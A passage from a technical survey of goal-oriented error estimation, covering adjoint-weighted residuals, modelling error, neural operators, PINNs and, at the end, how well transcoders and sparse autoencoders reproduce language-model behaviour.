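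Further refinement does not fix this. If the output error shrinks like $h^k$, the effectivity index tends to $1 - (1/2)^k$, which is 0.75 for $k = 2$ and 0.5 for $k = 1$. A user who knows $k$ can divide the estimate by this factor, but corners and material interfaces often reduce $k$ by an unknown amount. Higher-order functions don't have this limit if they make the output converge faster. The perfect scores in the table are better than a user should usually expect, because the adjoint solution in this example is itself a parabola.

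The adjoint solution supplies the weights for step 4. Without an adjoint, the program could estimate the change in $u_h$ directly in the richer set of functions, and *Linearization Errors* shows that a linearised version of that calculation gives an identical estimate. But if the output is the value at one point, the direct calculation gives the error at that point without showing which cells caused it.

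### How much refinement saves

Becker and colleagues ran the loop on a cross-section of a human artery containing a plaque that might rupture. The output was the total displacement, horizontal plus vertical, over a region relevant to the rupture. The initial mesh had 1,242 cells and a relative output error of 38.3%. After two rounds of refinement, the error was 5.2% with 2,079 cells, fewer than half the number that halving the mesh size everywhere would have produced. Much of the refinement was along the boundary between the soft core of the plaque and the surrounding tissue, which is about 55 times stiffer. Four more rounds reduced the error only to 3.4%, with 15,028 cells.

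Endtmayer and colleagues compared adaptive with uniform refinement on a nonlinear equation in which the material conducts better where the gradient is steeper. Their output was the solution's value at the centre of a square, where the exact solution comes to a point like the tip of a cone. Adaptive refinement needed fewer than 10,000 unknowns to reach the accuracy that uniform refinement reached with more than 1,000,000.

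That comparison exaggerates the saving in computing time. The adaptive run took about twenty rounds to reach 8,481 unknowns, and the algorithm solves the original nonlinear problem twice in each round, once in the ordinary set of functions and once in an enriched one. The test also suits adaptive refinement, because one sharp point dominates the output.

Adaptive refinement helps less when the output depends on the whole solution. *Linearization Errors* describes tests on a square with a square hole, where the gradient becomes infinite at the four inner corners. For an output measured over one quarter of the domain, the error with adaptive refinement was less than a third of the error with uniform refinement at about 10,000 unknowns. For the integral over the whole domain, adaptive refinement began to help only on the finer meshes.

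### Several outputs at once

A user may need several outputs $J_1, \dots, J_N$ from the same simulation. Solving a separate adjoint problem for each becomes expensive, so Becker and colleagues combine them into one output,

$$J_c = w_1 J_1 + \dots + w_N J_N,$$

which needs only one adjoint solve. The difficulty is that errors have signs. If one output is too low by 0.3 and another is too high by 0.3, their plain sum is exactly right, and a program that controls only the sum will stop with both outputs wrong.

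The remedy is to give each weight the sign of the error it multiplies:

$$w_i = \omega_i \, \frac{\operatorname{sign}\big(J_i(u) - J_i(u_h)\big)}{|J_i(u_h)|}, \qquad \omega_i \ge 0.$$

For linear outputs, the error in $J_c$ is then a sum of relative errors that all count as positive, so it can be small only if every output with a substantial $\omega_i$ is accurate. In the example, the combined error before scaling is 0.6 instead of 0. (The formula needs some other scaling if an output is close to zero.)

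The signs depend on the exact solution, which is unknown. An older approach approximates the error itself by solving a third problem, in addition to the original and the adjoint. Endtmayer and colleagues instead replace $J_i(u)$ with the output of an enriched solution, which gives the right sign as long as the enriched output is closer to the exact value than the current output is. They tested this on four outputs of the same nonlinear equation, and all four converged faster than under uniform refinement, though they caution that this will not happen in every problem. They also concede that, with several outputs, one can question whether the method is worth the computation it takes compared with uniform refinement, but they reply that it also provides an error estimate, which uniform refinement alone does not.

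### Estimates and guaranteed bounds

A guaranteed bound is a number proved to be at least as large as the true error. The dual-weighted residual estimate is not a guaranteed bound, since it was $1/64$ when the error was $1/48$. Numerical analysts call an estimate *reliable* if the true error is at most $C$ times the estimate for some fixed constant $C$. Reliability is a weaker property because $C$ need not be known.

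Proofs of reliability usually need the *saturation assumption*, which requires the enriched solution to give a noticeably better output than the current one. Let $E = J(u) - J(\tilde u)$ be the true error and $J(u^{(2)})$ the output of the enriched solution. The assumption is that for some fixed $b < 1$,

$$|J(u) - J(u^{(2)})| \le b \, |E|.$$

If the estimate keeps every term in the error formula, it equals $\eta = J(u^{(2)}) - J(\tilde u)$. Then $E - \eta = J(u) - J(u^{(2)})$, so $\eta$ differs from $E$ by at most $b|E|$, and

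$$(1 - b)\,|E| \le |\eta| \le (1 + b)\,|E|.$$

The effectivity index therefore lies between $1 - b$ and $1 + b$, and the true error is at most $|\eta|/(1-b)$. In the Poisson example with a mesh twice as fine, $b = 1/4$, and the index of 0.75 equals the lower limit. With $b = 0.9$, the true error could be ten times the estimate.

Endtmayer and colleagues prove these two-sided bounds for nonlinear equations and nonlinear outputs. The practical estimate omits the remainder term and the solver error, so proving the bounds for it requires a stronger assumption, under which those terms are also small.

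This would give a guaranteed bound if anyone knew $b$. Granzow, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on the Reliability of Goal-Oriented Error Estimates*, know of no general way to verify the assumption for nonlinear outputs. The assumption also fails if errors cancel so that the current output is exactly right while the enriched output has some error. Earlier work found data for which the corresponding assumption about the energy norm fails on coarse meshes.

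In the test with the cone-shaped solution, the assumption appeared to hold on the adapted meshes. The practical estimate was erratic at first, with an effectivity index of 0.24 for 9 unknowns and 1.84 for 25. The index was 0.92 by 8,481 unknowns and within 1% of the ideal value of 1 beyond 100,000. But on uniformly refined meshes it was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so the estimate was five to ten times too small. Endtmayer and colleagues suspect that $b$ is close to 1 on these meshes, because uniform refinement leaves the enriched solution with much the same difficulty at the tip as the ordinary one. So even for the same equation and output, the formula can be accurate or badly misleading depending on how the user refines the mesh.

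All of these indices require the true error, which is available only in tests. One way to get it is to choose a solution and then work out the load that would produce it. Another is to use the solution on a very fine mesh as the reference. Endtmayer and colleagues used a mesh with 22 million unknowns for the four-output test.

### What linearisation leaves out

The *linearisation error* is the part of the output error that the adjoint weights do not capture because of nonlinearity in the equations or the output. The averaged formula of Becker and Rannacher removes most of it, but many programs use only the primal residual.

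*Linearization Errors* measures the effect on the equation

$$-\nabla \cdot \big[(1 + \alpha u^2) \nabla u\big] = f,$$

where $\alpha$ sets how nonlinear the problem is. The output was the integral of $u$, the mesh had 192 elements, and the reference was the output of a quadratic solution on the same mesh. With $\alpha = 0$ the estimate matched the reference error exactly. It was 4% too large for $\alpha = 0.0001$ and 45% too large for $\alpha = 0.001$. For $\alpha = 0.01$ it was 146 times too large, and for $\alpha = 0.1$ it was 2.8 times too large.

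An effectivity index is hard to interpret when the true error is close to zero. The index of 146 at $\alpha = 0.01$ makes the estimate look worse than it was, because the error happened to be almost zero, about 0.0008, while the estimate was 0.11. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate was further off in absolute terms, by 0.17, but the error was larger too.

The estimates were less accurate for nonlinear outputs. With $\alpha = 0.01$ on the same mesh, the index was 0.76 for the integral of $u^3$ over a quarter of the domain. It was $-0.13$ for the integral of the squared gradient and $-0.28$ for the integral of the gradient's length, so both of these estimates had the wrong sign. Refining the mesh brought the index close to 1 for the $u^3$ output but not for the two gradient outputs, and adding the estimate to either gradient output made that output less accurate. All three outputs came from the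 same equation, which suggests that the curvature of the outputs themselves caused the poor estimates.

Granzow, Bond and colleagues explain how this can happen, even when the equation is linear and the adjoint solution is exact. If the output's rate of change at $u_h$ has the form

$$J'(u_h)(v) = a(v, \psi_h) \qquad \text{for some } \psi_h \text{ in } V_h,$$

then $\psi_h$ is itself the adjoint solution. The residual is zero for every function in $V_h$, so the estimate is zero, whatever the error is.

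The energy $\int_0^1 (u')^2 \, dx$ is an output of this kind. In the two-element Poisson problem, putting $v = u$ into the weak form with $f = 1$ gives $\int_0^1 (u')^2 \, dx = \int_0^1 u \, dx$, and the discrete solution satisfies the same equality. The two outputs therefore have the same exact and computed values, and the error is again $1/48$. But the derivative of the energy at $u_h$ is $2\int_0^1 u_h' v' \, dx$, so the exact adjoint solution is $2u_h$ and the estimate is zero. If the same quantity is written as $\int_0^1 u \, dx$, the exact adjoint gives an estimate of $1/48$.

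Granzow and colleagues confirmed the problem numerically for a linear Poisson equation on the square with a square hole. The energy was about 670. With linear elements of size $1/8$, the true error was about 46, but the estimate was below $10^{-10}$. Raising the order of the adjoint solution to four made no difference. An adaptive loop would have stopped on the first mesh, with an error of about 7%. They accept that few people would choose an energy as their only output, but it may be one of several quantities in a combined output, where nobody would notice that the estimate left out its error.

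The averaged formula works for the energy in the two-element example. If the adjoint is linearised at the exact solution, which a program would have to approximate, the primal residual term is $1/24$ and the adjoint residual term is zero, so their average is $1/48$. The estimate in *Linearization Errors* that keeps the curvature terms also works for such outputs, but it requires solving the full nonlinear problem in the richer set of functions. The paper therefore recommends it mainly for coarse meshes, where that solve is practical and a misleadingly small estimate could stop the loop too early.

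The same terms provide a test of the adjoint code. For a linear output, the ordinary estimate plus the linearisation term must equal the difference between the coarse and enriched outputs. That difference comes only from the code for the original problem, so a mismatch suggests a mistake in the adjoint code.

### Comparing two evaluations of the output

*Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (Shun Zhang, November 2026) estimates the error in an output by computing the output in two ways that would agree if the solution were exact, and taking the difference. The method applies to linear diffusion equations, which may also include transport by a flow and a reaction term.

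For pure diffusion with zero boundary values, the equation is $-\nabla \cdot (A \nabla u) = f$, where $A$ is now the conductivity of the material. It splits into two first-order equations by introducing the flux $\sigma$, such as a flow of heat:

$$\sigma + A \nabla u = 0, \qquad \nabla \cdot \sigma = f.$$

The adjoint problem splits in the same way, with an adjoint flux $\sigma^*$ and the readout $g$ in place of $f$. The program computes approximations $u_h$, $z_h$, $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_h^*$ to all four unknowns. The fluxes can be computed in a separate solve, so almost any existing method that gives continuous solutions can be used for $u_h$ and $z_h$.

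The first evaluation uses only $u_h$ and $z_h$. It is the corrected output of Giles and Süli,

$$J_0 = \int g u_h \, dx + \int f z_h \, dx - \int A \nabla u_h \cdot \nabla z_h \, dx.$$

The second uses the fluxes in place of the gradients:

$$J_1 = \int A^{-1} \sigma_h \cdot \sigma_h^* \, dx + \int (f - \nabla \cdot \sigma_h)\, z_h \, dx + \int (g - \nabla \cdot \sigma_h^*)\, u_h \, dx.$$

Integrating the divergence terms by parts and subtracting gives the *signed gap*,

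$$J_1 - J_0 = \int A^{-1} (\sigma_h + A \nabla u_h) \cdot (\sigma_h^* + A \nabla z_h) \, dx.$$

Each bracket measures the mismatch between a computed flux and the corresponding computed gradient. The identity is exact for any four approximations, however inaccurate.

The same brackets also give a product bound. For each problem, the program combines the size of the bracket with the size of the defect in the balance equation $\nabla \cdot \sigma = f$. It then multiplies the results for the two problems. For pure diffusion with fluxes that satisfy the balance equations exactly, the product is a guaranteed bound. With transport, it is a bound only up to a constant that depends on the problem.

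The two-element mesh shows the difference between the gap and the product. Suppose again that the load acts on the left half and the output is the integral over the right half. A standard method that solves for the fluxes directly computes both exactly here. The first bracket is then nonzero only on the left and the second only on the right. Their product is zero everywhere, so the gap is zero and equals the true output error, while the product bound is still $1/96$.

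In general, neither evaluation is exact. If the true output lies between $J_0$ and $J_1$, the gap equals the sum of the two errors, which is between one and two times the larger error. If both evaluations are too high or both too low, the gap equals the difference between the errors, which is less than the larger error.

Zhang's tests used two-dimensional problems with known or very accurate outputs. This table gives results from the final meshes, which each had between 200,000 and slightly over 250,000 vertices. The last two columns divide the gap and the product bound by the larger of the two errors.

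| Test problem | Larger error | Gap ÷ larger error | Product bound ÷ larger error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load and output in opposite corners of a square | $2.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.44 | 18 |
| Transport with thin boundary layers | $4.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.72 | 212 |
| Flux over a small triangle in an L-shaped domain | $7.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1.08 | 6.0 |
| Flux through one side of an L-shaped domain | $4.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | 1.57 | 3.2 |

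In the boundary-layer problem, the product bound was 295 times the error in $J_0$ alone. Both the product and the gap shrank in inverse proportion to the number of vertices, so a program that refined the mesh until the product reached the tolerance would have needed about 123 times as many vertices as one that used the gap.

Zhang therefore uses the gap to decide when to stop but still refines according to the two norms. When the load and the output are in opposite corners, the original problem has its largest defects in one corner and the adjoint problem in the other. Multiplying the two problems' defects in each cell would give a value near zero everywhere. Zhang instead scales the squared defects of the two problems to the same total size and adds them in each cell, so that a large defect in either problem leads to refinement.

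The dual-weighted residual estimate is also a difference between two evaluations of the output $J_0$, one using an ordinary adjoint solution and the other using a better one. It works when the second value is much more accurate than the first. In the opposite-corners and boundary-layer problems, a quadratic adjoint easily met this condition and gave an effectivity index of 1.00. The gap was a less accurate estimate, at about twice the error in $J_0$.

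The result was different for a square whose quarters differ in conductivity by a factor of about 161. The solution changes extremely sharply where the quarters meet, and quadratic functions approximate it there hardly better than linear ones. The dual-weighted residual estimate was only 22% of the true error, while the gap was 1.84 times the true error. The dual-weighted residual estimate is sharper for smooth problems but can be much too small near a strong singularity, so a user may want to compute the gap as well.

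The gap can also fail. If the program obtains a flux by differentiating $u_h$ instead of computing it independently, the corresponding bracket is zero and so is the gap, no matter how large the error. The gap is also too small when the two evaluations have similar errors with the same sign. This happened on two of the 33 meshes in the boundary-layer sequence, where the gap was less than half the larger error. A user can't detect this from the computed numbers, so the gap is an estimate, not a guaranteed bound. Zhang recommends reporting both values and their midpoint. The midpoint is often more accurate than either, although $J_1$ was better in the third problem in the table.

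A more serious failure occurs when the equation contains a large reaction term $cu$, which can represent, for instance, a substance being used up at rate $c$. The errors in $J_0$ and $J_1$ then share a term proportional to $c$, which cancels in the gap. In a test with $c = 10^8$, both errors were 0.83 and the gap was 0.0002, so a program with a tolerance of 0.001 would have stopped. These are absolute errors, and the output itself also grows with $c$. A third evaluation, which uses only the fluxes, doesn't contain the shared term, and its difference from $J_0$ matched the error in $J_0$ to within 0.03%. But with $c = 10$, where transport mattered more, that difference was 255 times the error in $J_0$. Zhang chooses between the two gaps using the ratio $|\mathbf{b}|/\sqrt{\epsilon c}$, where $\mathbf{b}$ is the flow velocity and $\epsilon$ the diffusion coefficient. The third evaluation is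 suitable only when this ratio is small, which the user can check before running anything.

Computing the integrals also introduces errors that none of these estimates cover. In the test with $c = 10^8$, a simple three-point integration rule would have introduced an error of about 0.5, more than a thousand times the error in the third evaluation. Zhang used a 19-point rule instead.

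## Estimating the error made by a simplified model

In the examples so far, the error came from using too coarse a mesh. A program can also save computation by solving simpler equations, for instance by treating a composite material as uniform or by leaving viscosity out of a flow. The resulting difference in the output, relative to a more detailed model, is called the *modelling error*. *Estimation of Modeling Error in Computational Mechanics* (Oden and Prudhomme, 2002) extends the dual-weighted residual method to estimate this error. The more detailed model may itself describe the real material or flow imperfectly.

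### Putting the simple solution into the detailed equations

Let the detailed model be $Au = b$ and the simple one $A_0 u_0 = b$. Inserting $u_0$ into the detailed equations leaves the residual

$$r = b - A u_0 = (A_0 - A)\, u_0.$$

The linear identity holds for any approximation, so the output error is again $z \cdot r$, where $z$ is the adjoint solution of the detailed model. To avoid solving for $z$, the program can use the simple model's adjoint instead, $A_0^{\mathsf T} z_0 = g$:

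$$J(u) - J(u_0) = z_0 \cdot r + (z - z_0) \cdot r.$$

For a coarse mesh, the corresponding first term was zero by Galerkin orthogonality. Here, $z_0 \cdot r$ is usually nonzero because $u_0$ satisfies the simple equations instead of the detailed ones. Two solves of the simple model are enough to compute it.

Take a rod of length 1 with its left end at temperature zero and one unit of heat per second entering at the right. The conductivity $k$ is 1 in the left half and 0.8 in the right half, and the output is the temperature at the right end. The slope of the temperature is $1/k$, so the output is $0.5 + 0.625 = 1.125$. A simple model with conductivity $k_0 = 1$ everywhere gives 1, an error of 0.125. The weighted residual is

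$$r(z_0) = \int_0^1 (k_0 - k)\, u_0' \, z_0' \, dx.$$

Both slopes are 1, so the left half contributes nothing and the right half contributes $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. This estimate is 80% of the true error, 0.125. The detailed adjoint has a slope of 1.25 on the right and would give the true error exactly.

For nonlinear problems, Oden and Prudhomme's formula is the Becker–Rannacher theorem with the extra term $\rho(z_0)$. That term appeared earlier as the error contributed by stopping the solver too soon. It is normally the main part of a modelling error estimate.

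The method requires the detailed equations but not their solution. *Multiscale Modeling of Physical Phenomena* (Oden, Prudhomme and colleagues, 2006) calls the detailed model the base model and treats it as a reference that may never be solved. The program only has to evaluate the base model's equations at $u_0$, so $u_0$ must be in a form that can be substituted into them. If the detailed model tracks individual atoms and the simple one treats the material as continuous, the program first has to convert the simple solution into atomic positions. *Reliability of Atomistic-Continuum Modeling Simulations for Problems in Molecular Statics* (Prudhomme, Bauman and Oden) estimates errors in a model that combines the two descriptions. The model simulates a tiny tip pressing into a material, and the output is the force under the tip.

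### Bounding what the estimate leaves out

Simple models often use averages, which can make the estimate zero even when there is an error. If $k_0$ is 0.9, the mean of the rod's two conductivities, the computed temperature is about 1.111 and the error is about 0.014. The two halves contribute about $-0.062$ and $+0.062$ to $r(z_0)$, so they cancel. The whole error comes from the other term, which for a linear problem is $a(e, \varepsilon)$, with $e = u - u_0$ and $\varepsilon = z - z_0$.

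Oden and Prudhomme bound this term for elastic composites. They rewrite it as

$$a(e, \varepsilon) = \tfrac14 \|s e + s^{-1} \varepsilon\|^2 - \tfrac14 \|s e - s^{-1}\varepsilon\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the energy norm and the number $s$ balances the sizes of the two errors. They then bound each norm from above and below using only the simple solutions and the two sets of material coefficients. Adding $r(z_0)$ gives an interval that contains the true modelling error. For the rod with $k_0 = 0.9$, the interval runs from 0 to 0.014, and its upper end is exactly the true error.

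These bounds are guaranteed, but the proof assumes that $u_0$ and $z_0$ solve the simple model exactly and that the detailed problem has an energy norm. According to Oden and Prudhomme, tests on many composites in two and three dimensions typically gave effectivity indices near 1.0 or 1.1.

In practice, the program solves the simple model on a mesh and gets $u_{0,h}$ instead of $u_0$. The total error then has two parts:

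$$J(u) - J(u_{0,h}) = \underbrace{J(u) - J(u_0)}_{\text{modelling error}} + \underbrace{J(u_0) - J(u_{0,h})}_{\text{mesh error}}.$$

Inserting $u_{0,h}$, the simplified model's solution computed on a mesh, into the detailed equations gives an estimate of the total error. Oden and colleagues estimate the mesh error separately with the ordinary method and subtract it from the total to estimate the modelling error. A user can then tell whether to refine the mesh or improve the model.

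### Choosing where to use the detailed model

Because $r(z_0)$ is an integral over the object, a program can split it into contributions from each region. In the rod with $k_0 = 1$, the whole estimate comes from the right half, and using the true conductivity there makes the output exact. For a composite, the program can start with a uniform material, restore the real structure in the regions that contribute most and solve again, repeating both steps until the estimate is below the tolerance. The final model may describe different regions at different scales. Oden and colleagues call procedures of this type Goals algorithms.

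Adaptive modelling saves time only if estimating the error takes much less work than running the detailed model. *Goal-oriented modelling-error estimation for hierarchical models of a different type* (Cnossen, 2007) concludes that the estimate must therefore use the simple model's adjoint, because computing the detailed model's adjoint would cancel the time saved. The simple adjoint gave less accurate estimates in the cases Cnossen studied, which compared flow models with and without diffusion. The estimates improved as the diffusion became weaker and the two models became more alike.

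Those models also need different boundary conditions. If a flow carries a substance without diffusion, the model needs a prescribed value only where the flow enters. Adding diffusion requires a condition at the exit too, which the simple solution generally violates. Cnossen found that the estimator must include the resulting boundary residual as well as the residual inside the domain.

The estimates can also help fit a model to data. In *Goal-oriented a-posteriori estimation of model error as an aid to parameter estimation*, Jha and Oden (2022) use them when calibrating the parameters of detailed models.

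### Reduced-order models and neural operators

A *reduced-order model* restricts the solution to a combination of a few fixed patterns, called modes. Proper orthogonal decomposition (POD), a common way to find them, takes a collection of detailed solutions and picks the modes that reproduce them with the smallest squared error. The program then only has to compute how much of each mode to use.

The two-entry system from the first section, whose solution is $(10, 1)$, shows how this can fail. With $(1, 0)$ as the only mode, the reduced model returns $(10, 0)$, which has an output error of 2 and a residual of $(0, 0.1)$. An adjoint solution restricted to the same mode is $(0.1, 0)$, so the estimate is zero, as it is with an adjoint from the same mesh. POD would produce nearly this mode if the first entry varied much more than the second across the collection, because POD, like FVU, does not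 depend on the readout.

A *neural operator* is a network that learns to map an equation's inputs, such as a conductivity that varies over space, to the whole solution. *Learning inadequacy of Bayesian neural operators for PDE-constrained inference and design* (Singh, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests two designs. One is partly a reduced-order model, in which the network predicts the coefficients of 20 POD modes. The other, DeepONet, learns its own patterns in place of the POD modes.

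Singh and colleagues estimate the error in the network's prediction by inserting the prediction into the detailed equations and solving a linearised version of them for the error, which is one step of Newton's method. They prove that the average error in this estimate is at most $\gamma L/2$ times the average squared error in the prediction, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the derivative of the equations changes and $\gamma$ is an upper bound on the size of that derivative's inverse. In the earlier example $u^2 = 4$ with the approximation 1.9, $L = 2$ and $\gamma = 1/3.8$, so the bound is about 0.0026, which equals the actual error in the estimate.

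The result is an estimate of the error in the whole solution, so one solve is enough to estimate the error in every output. But without adjoint weights, it doesn't show which defects caused the error in a particular output.

To avoid solving the linearised equations for every new input, Singh and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the error. They trained one version on residual estimates and another on the network's actual errors, which require full simulations. Both versions brought the average error in the corrected solution below 2%, and the residual version was slightly better. For the POD design, the residual version also reduced the time needed to generate the data by about 45%.

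On a nonlinear reaction–diffusion equation, the average error of networks trained only on simulations levelled off at about 9.5% for the POD design and 6.5% for DeepONet, even with 8,192 simulations. With 512 simulations and 512 residual estimates, the error was about 1% for both designs, and with 4,096 of each it was about 0.3%. Adding simulations alone did not remove the error from the networks' design and training, but the residual provided information about that error.

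The correction made a larger difference when the solution was used in a further calculation. In one test, Singh and colleagues used a scan to infer how a brain tumour grows. They scored the reconstructed tumour by its overlap with the tumour core in the scan, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The detailed model scored 0.932, the uncorrected network 0.724 and the corrected one 0.918. The averages for four more patients were similar. The residual covered only the final time step, and networks supplied the tumour's previous state and its nutrients, so it could miss errors in those inputs.

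Another test optimised an insulating pad for a building. The corrected network led to nearly the same design as the detailed model, but without the correction the design had too much heat-conducting fibre and exceeded the insulation limit. The optimisation took 18 minutes instead of 178 hours. The simulations and training needed to build the network brought the total to 67 hours, so the speedup for a single design was less than threefold.

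The size of the residual alone is a poor guide to which approximation is best. In *Shared Physics Responses Recover Hidden Rankings in Neural Operator Libraries*, Liang and Liu (2026) ranked several networks' predictions of the same solution without computing the true solution. They combined the predictions into one state, corrected it with a single linearised solve and ranked each prediction by its distance from the corrected state. On two equations, this method ordered 99.59% of pairs correctly, compared with 67.83% for ranking by the size of the residual. On one of those equations, ranking by rigorous error bounds computed separately for each network ordered 82.7% correctly.

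One solve is enough to rank the networks because the difference between two networks' squared errors is linear in the unknown solution. Each comparison is therefore a linear output with its own adjoint, and the corrected state gives the estimates for all of them. The ranking can be right even if the corrected state is not very accurate. In a test on compressible flow, all ten comparisons were right, although the corrected state was better than the best network in only four of the ten cases.

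### Physics-informed networks

A *physics-informed neural network* (PINN) represents one solution instead of a family of solutions. It takes a position $x$ and returns $u(x)$, and is trained to make the squared residual of the differential equation small at a sample of points. It needs no mesh, which is useful in problems with many dimensions. The related Deep Ritz method minimises an energy that is lowest at the true solution.

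*Neural network guided adjoint computations in dual weighted residual error estimation* (Roth, Schröder and Wick, 2021) uses finite elements for the solution and a neural network for the adjoint. *Multigoal-Oriented Dual-Weighted-Residual Error Estimation Using Deep Neural Networks* (Chakraborty, Wick and colleagues, 2021) uses networks for both and handles several outputs. It presents its estimate as an upper bound on the error, but dual-weighted residual estimates generally aren't upper bounds.

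Govoeyi and Richter (2026), in *Goal oriented error estimation for adaptive sampling of PINNS*, also use networks for both, and they use the estimate to choose the training points. For the Poisson equation, apart from a boundary term, their estimate is

$$\eta = \int \left( f \tilde z - \nabla \tilde u \cdot \nabla \tilde z \right) dx,$$

where $\tilde u$ and $\tilde z$ are the two networks' outputs.

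The estimate is zero when two finite element solutions come from the same mesh, but it can be nonzero when the two networks have the same architecture. Galerkin orthogonality relies on a linear space, and the functions a network can represent don't form one. For example, a network with one hidden neuron can represent $\tanh(x)$ or $\tanh(x+1)$ but not their sum. Training therefore doesn't force the residual to vanish for every function the adjoint network could represent.

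Without orthogonality, it is harder to find where the error comes from. In Govoeyi and Richter's tests, the total estimate was accurate, but its local contributions were large and mostly cancelled each other out. Finite element programs subtract an interpolant from the weight. Govoeyi and Richter instead subtract a second adjoint network, whose inner parameters they copy from the solution network and freeze. At an exact minimum of the Deep Ritz energy, the residual is zero when tested against networks with these inner parameters, so the subtraction doesn't change the total. An ordinary PINN minimises the squared residual instead, so the subtraction preserves the total only approximately.

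They then drew new training points with probability proportional to the size of the local contribution. They tested this on five Poisson problems, three with PINNs and two with Deep Ritz. In the first, the output was the integral of the solution over a square. The output error changed sign around training round 220, and the estimate followed it closely. In all five problems, the new points made the output error fall faster or reach a lower level. In a five-dimensional problem, the error ended about ten times smaller, although the results were noisy.

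These comparisons were with uniform sampling, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the adjoint weights. Sampling where the residual is large might also have helped. A PINN's loss is still zero at the true solution when the sampling points change, but the energy that Deep Ritz minimizes changes unless each point gets a compensating weight. Govoeyi and Richter acknowledge this and plan to include such weights in future work.

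They also can't fully explain why rough adjoint solutions work so well. Part of the reason may be that their algorithm trains the adjoint network first. In a linear problem, an accurate adjoint gives an accurate estimate even when the solution network is still poor.

A nonzero estimate can still miss much of the error. *A Posteriori Analysis of Neural Network Approximations of Partial Differential Equations* (Führer and Rojas, 2025) divides the residual into a part that a fixed, finite set of test functions can detect and a remainder. The detectable part is zero for a Galerkin solution, so the remainder accounts for the whole error, whereas both parts matter for a neural network. Some methods train only on the detectable part because it is computable, but that part can fall to zero while the true error stops decreasing. Führer and Rojas therefore add a computable upper estimate of the remainder,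 either to monitor the training or as part of the loss.

The analysis concerns norms, but an error estimate for a single output would have the same problem. If the adjoint weights came from the test functions used in training, the estimate would also fall to zero, whatever the true error was.

### Replacing part of a language model

Replacing a language model's MLPs with transcoders also fits this pattern, with the original MLPs corresponding to the detailed equations. A layer's residual is the original MLP's output minus the transcoder's, both computed on the input that the layer receives in the replacement model. Backpropagation gives approximate adjoint weights, and restoring the original MLP where the weighted residual is large would correspond to using the detailed model in one region. As with a PINN, the estimate need not be zero, but contributions from different layers can cancel,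 as those from the two halves of the rod did.

The main difference is that the detailed physical model may take too much computation to solve even once, whereas a researcher can run the original language model on the same prompt. Comparing its output with the replacement model's gives the error directly, so an estimator would be useful mainly for showing where the error comes from.

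## Choosing the quantity that a fidelity claim should target

A researcher has to choose which of a replacement model's outputs matters before estimating the error in it. Engineers usually know which output they need, such as a drag or a temperature. But a language model produces a score for every possible next token at every position, and none of these scores is the obvious choice.

A *fidelity claim* is a statement that a surrogate matches the original model in a named respect, on named inputs, to a named tolerance, such as "This transcoder explains 95% of the variance on web text." A safety claim concerns a particular behaviour, such as refusing to help build a weapon. Average reconstruction error weights directions in activation space by their variance, regardless of their effect on that behaviour, so a good reconstruction score doesn't support the safety claim. This is the argument for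 targeting a safety-relevant output instead.

The first step holds for most testable claims, but not for one as broad as "this model has no hidden dangers". The other two steps need more evidence.

### What a good reconstruction score leaves open

Losing a low-variance direction barely changes the FVU, no matter how much the output depends on that direction, as in the earlier example where the FVU was $1/101$.

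Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and sparsity but preserve different readouts. For example, suppose two inputs have activations $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. One reconstruction stretches the first to $(1.5, 0)$, and the other stretches the second to $(0, 1.5)$. Both have a squared error of 0.25 and one active feature per input, but each distorts only readouts of the entry it stretches.

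Deshpande's proposition concerns readouts that a researcher refits with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, after the reconstruction. A language model's later layers are fixed readouts because they keep their original weights. The conclusion is even simpler for them, as the example of $(9, 1)$ and $(10, 0)$ showed.

The same freedom exists in trained SAEs. Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs on the small version of GPT-2, an early language model. One SAE in each pair was trained only to minimise squared error, and the other was also trained to preserve refitted readouts. Reconstruction errors within each pair differed by at most 0.31%, but the second SAE distorted the readouts 10.6% to 11.4% less on average. It was noticeably better on 67% to 69% of random readouts and noticeably worse on about 9% to 10%. These differences are modest, but they don't appear in the reconstruction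 score.

The score is least informative when one direction dominates the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* splits FVU into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1 \, \mathrm{FVU}_1 + (1 - w_1)\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}},$$

where $w_1$ is the dominant direction's share of the variance. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so the first term nearly vanishes and the reported FVU is about $(1 - w_1)$ times the FVU of everything else. For the SAEs mentioned earlier that explained 99.96% of the variance, this understated the remaining error about 890-fold.

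Not every SAE has this problem. The dominant direction comes from a few extremely large activations, which some training pipelines rescale or remove. For one published GPT-2 SAE, the FVU outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original activation space, but only 1.03 times after normalisation. The dominant direction still matters, because the model uses it to control attention. Leaving it out of the score measures the remaining directions better, but still weights them by variance.

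In principle, variance and importance could still go together closely enough for FVU to be a good guide. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a case where they did not. They compared transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP and applies a trained linear map to the result. They scored both by FVU and by KL divergence, which compares the original model's next-token probabilities $p$ with the replacement's probabilities $q$:

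$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}.$$

The neurons' predictions were closer to the original's (lower KL divergence), but the neurons left substantially more variance unexplained (higher FVU). Adding more trained terms lowered their FVU but not their KL divergence.

The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas transcoders usually learn only to reproduce a layer's output. Without the map, the neurons did badly on both scores. The result therefore shows that the two scores can rank replacements differently, but not that neurons are inherently better.

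Shabalin and Piotrowski also conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. That may be too strong, because they averaged KL divergence over web text, where a feature that matters only on rare prompts would hardly affect the score. Transcoders did better than neurons at representing specific two-word phrases. The selected feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the selected neuron almost never did. The study doesn't test refusal, because it used only base models, which haven't had the later training that teaches a model to refuse.

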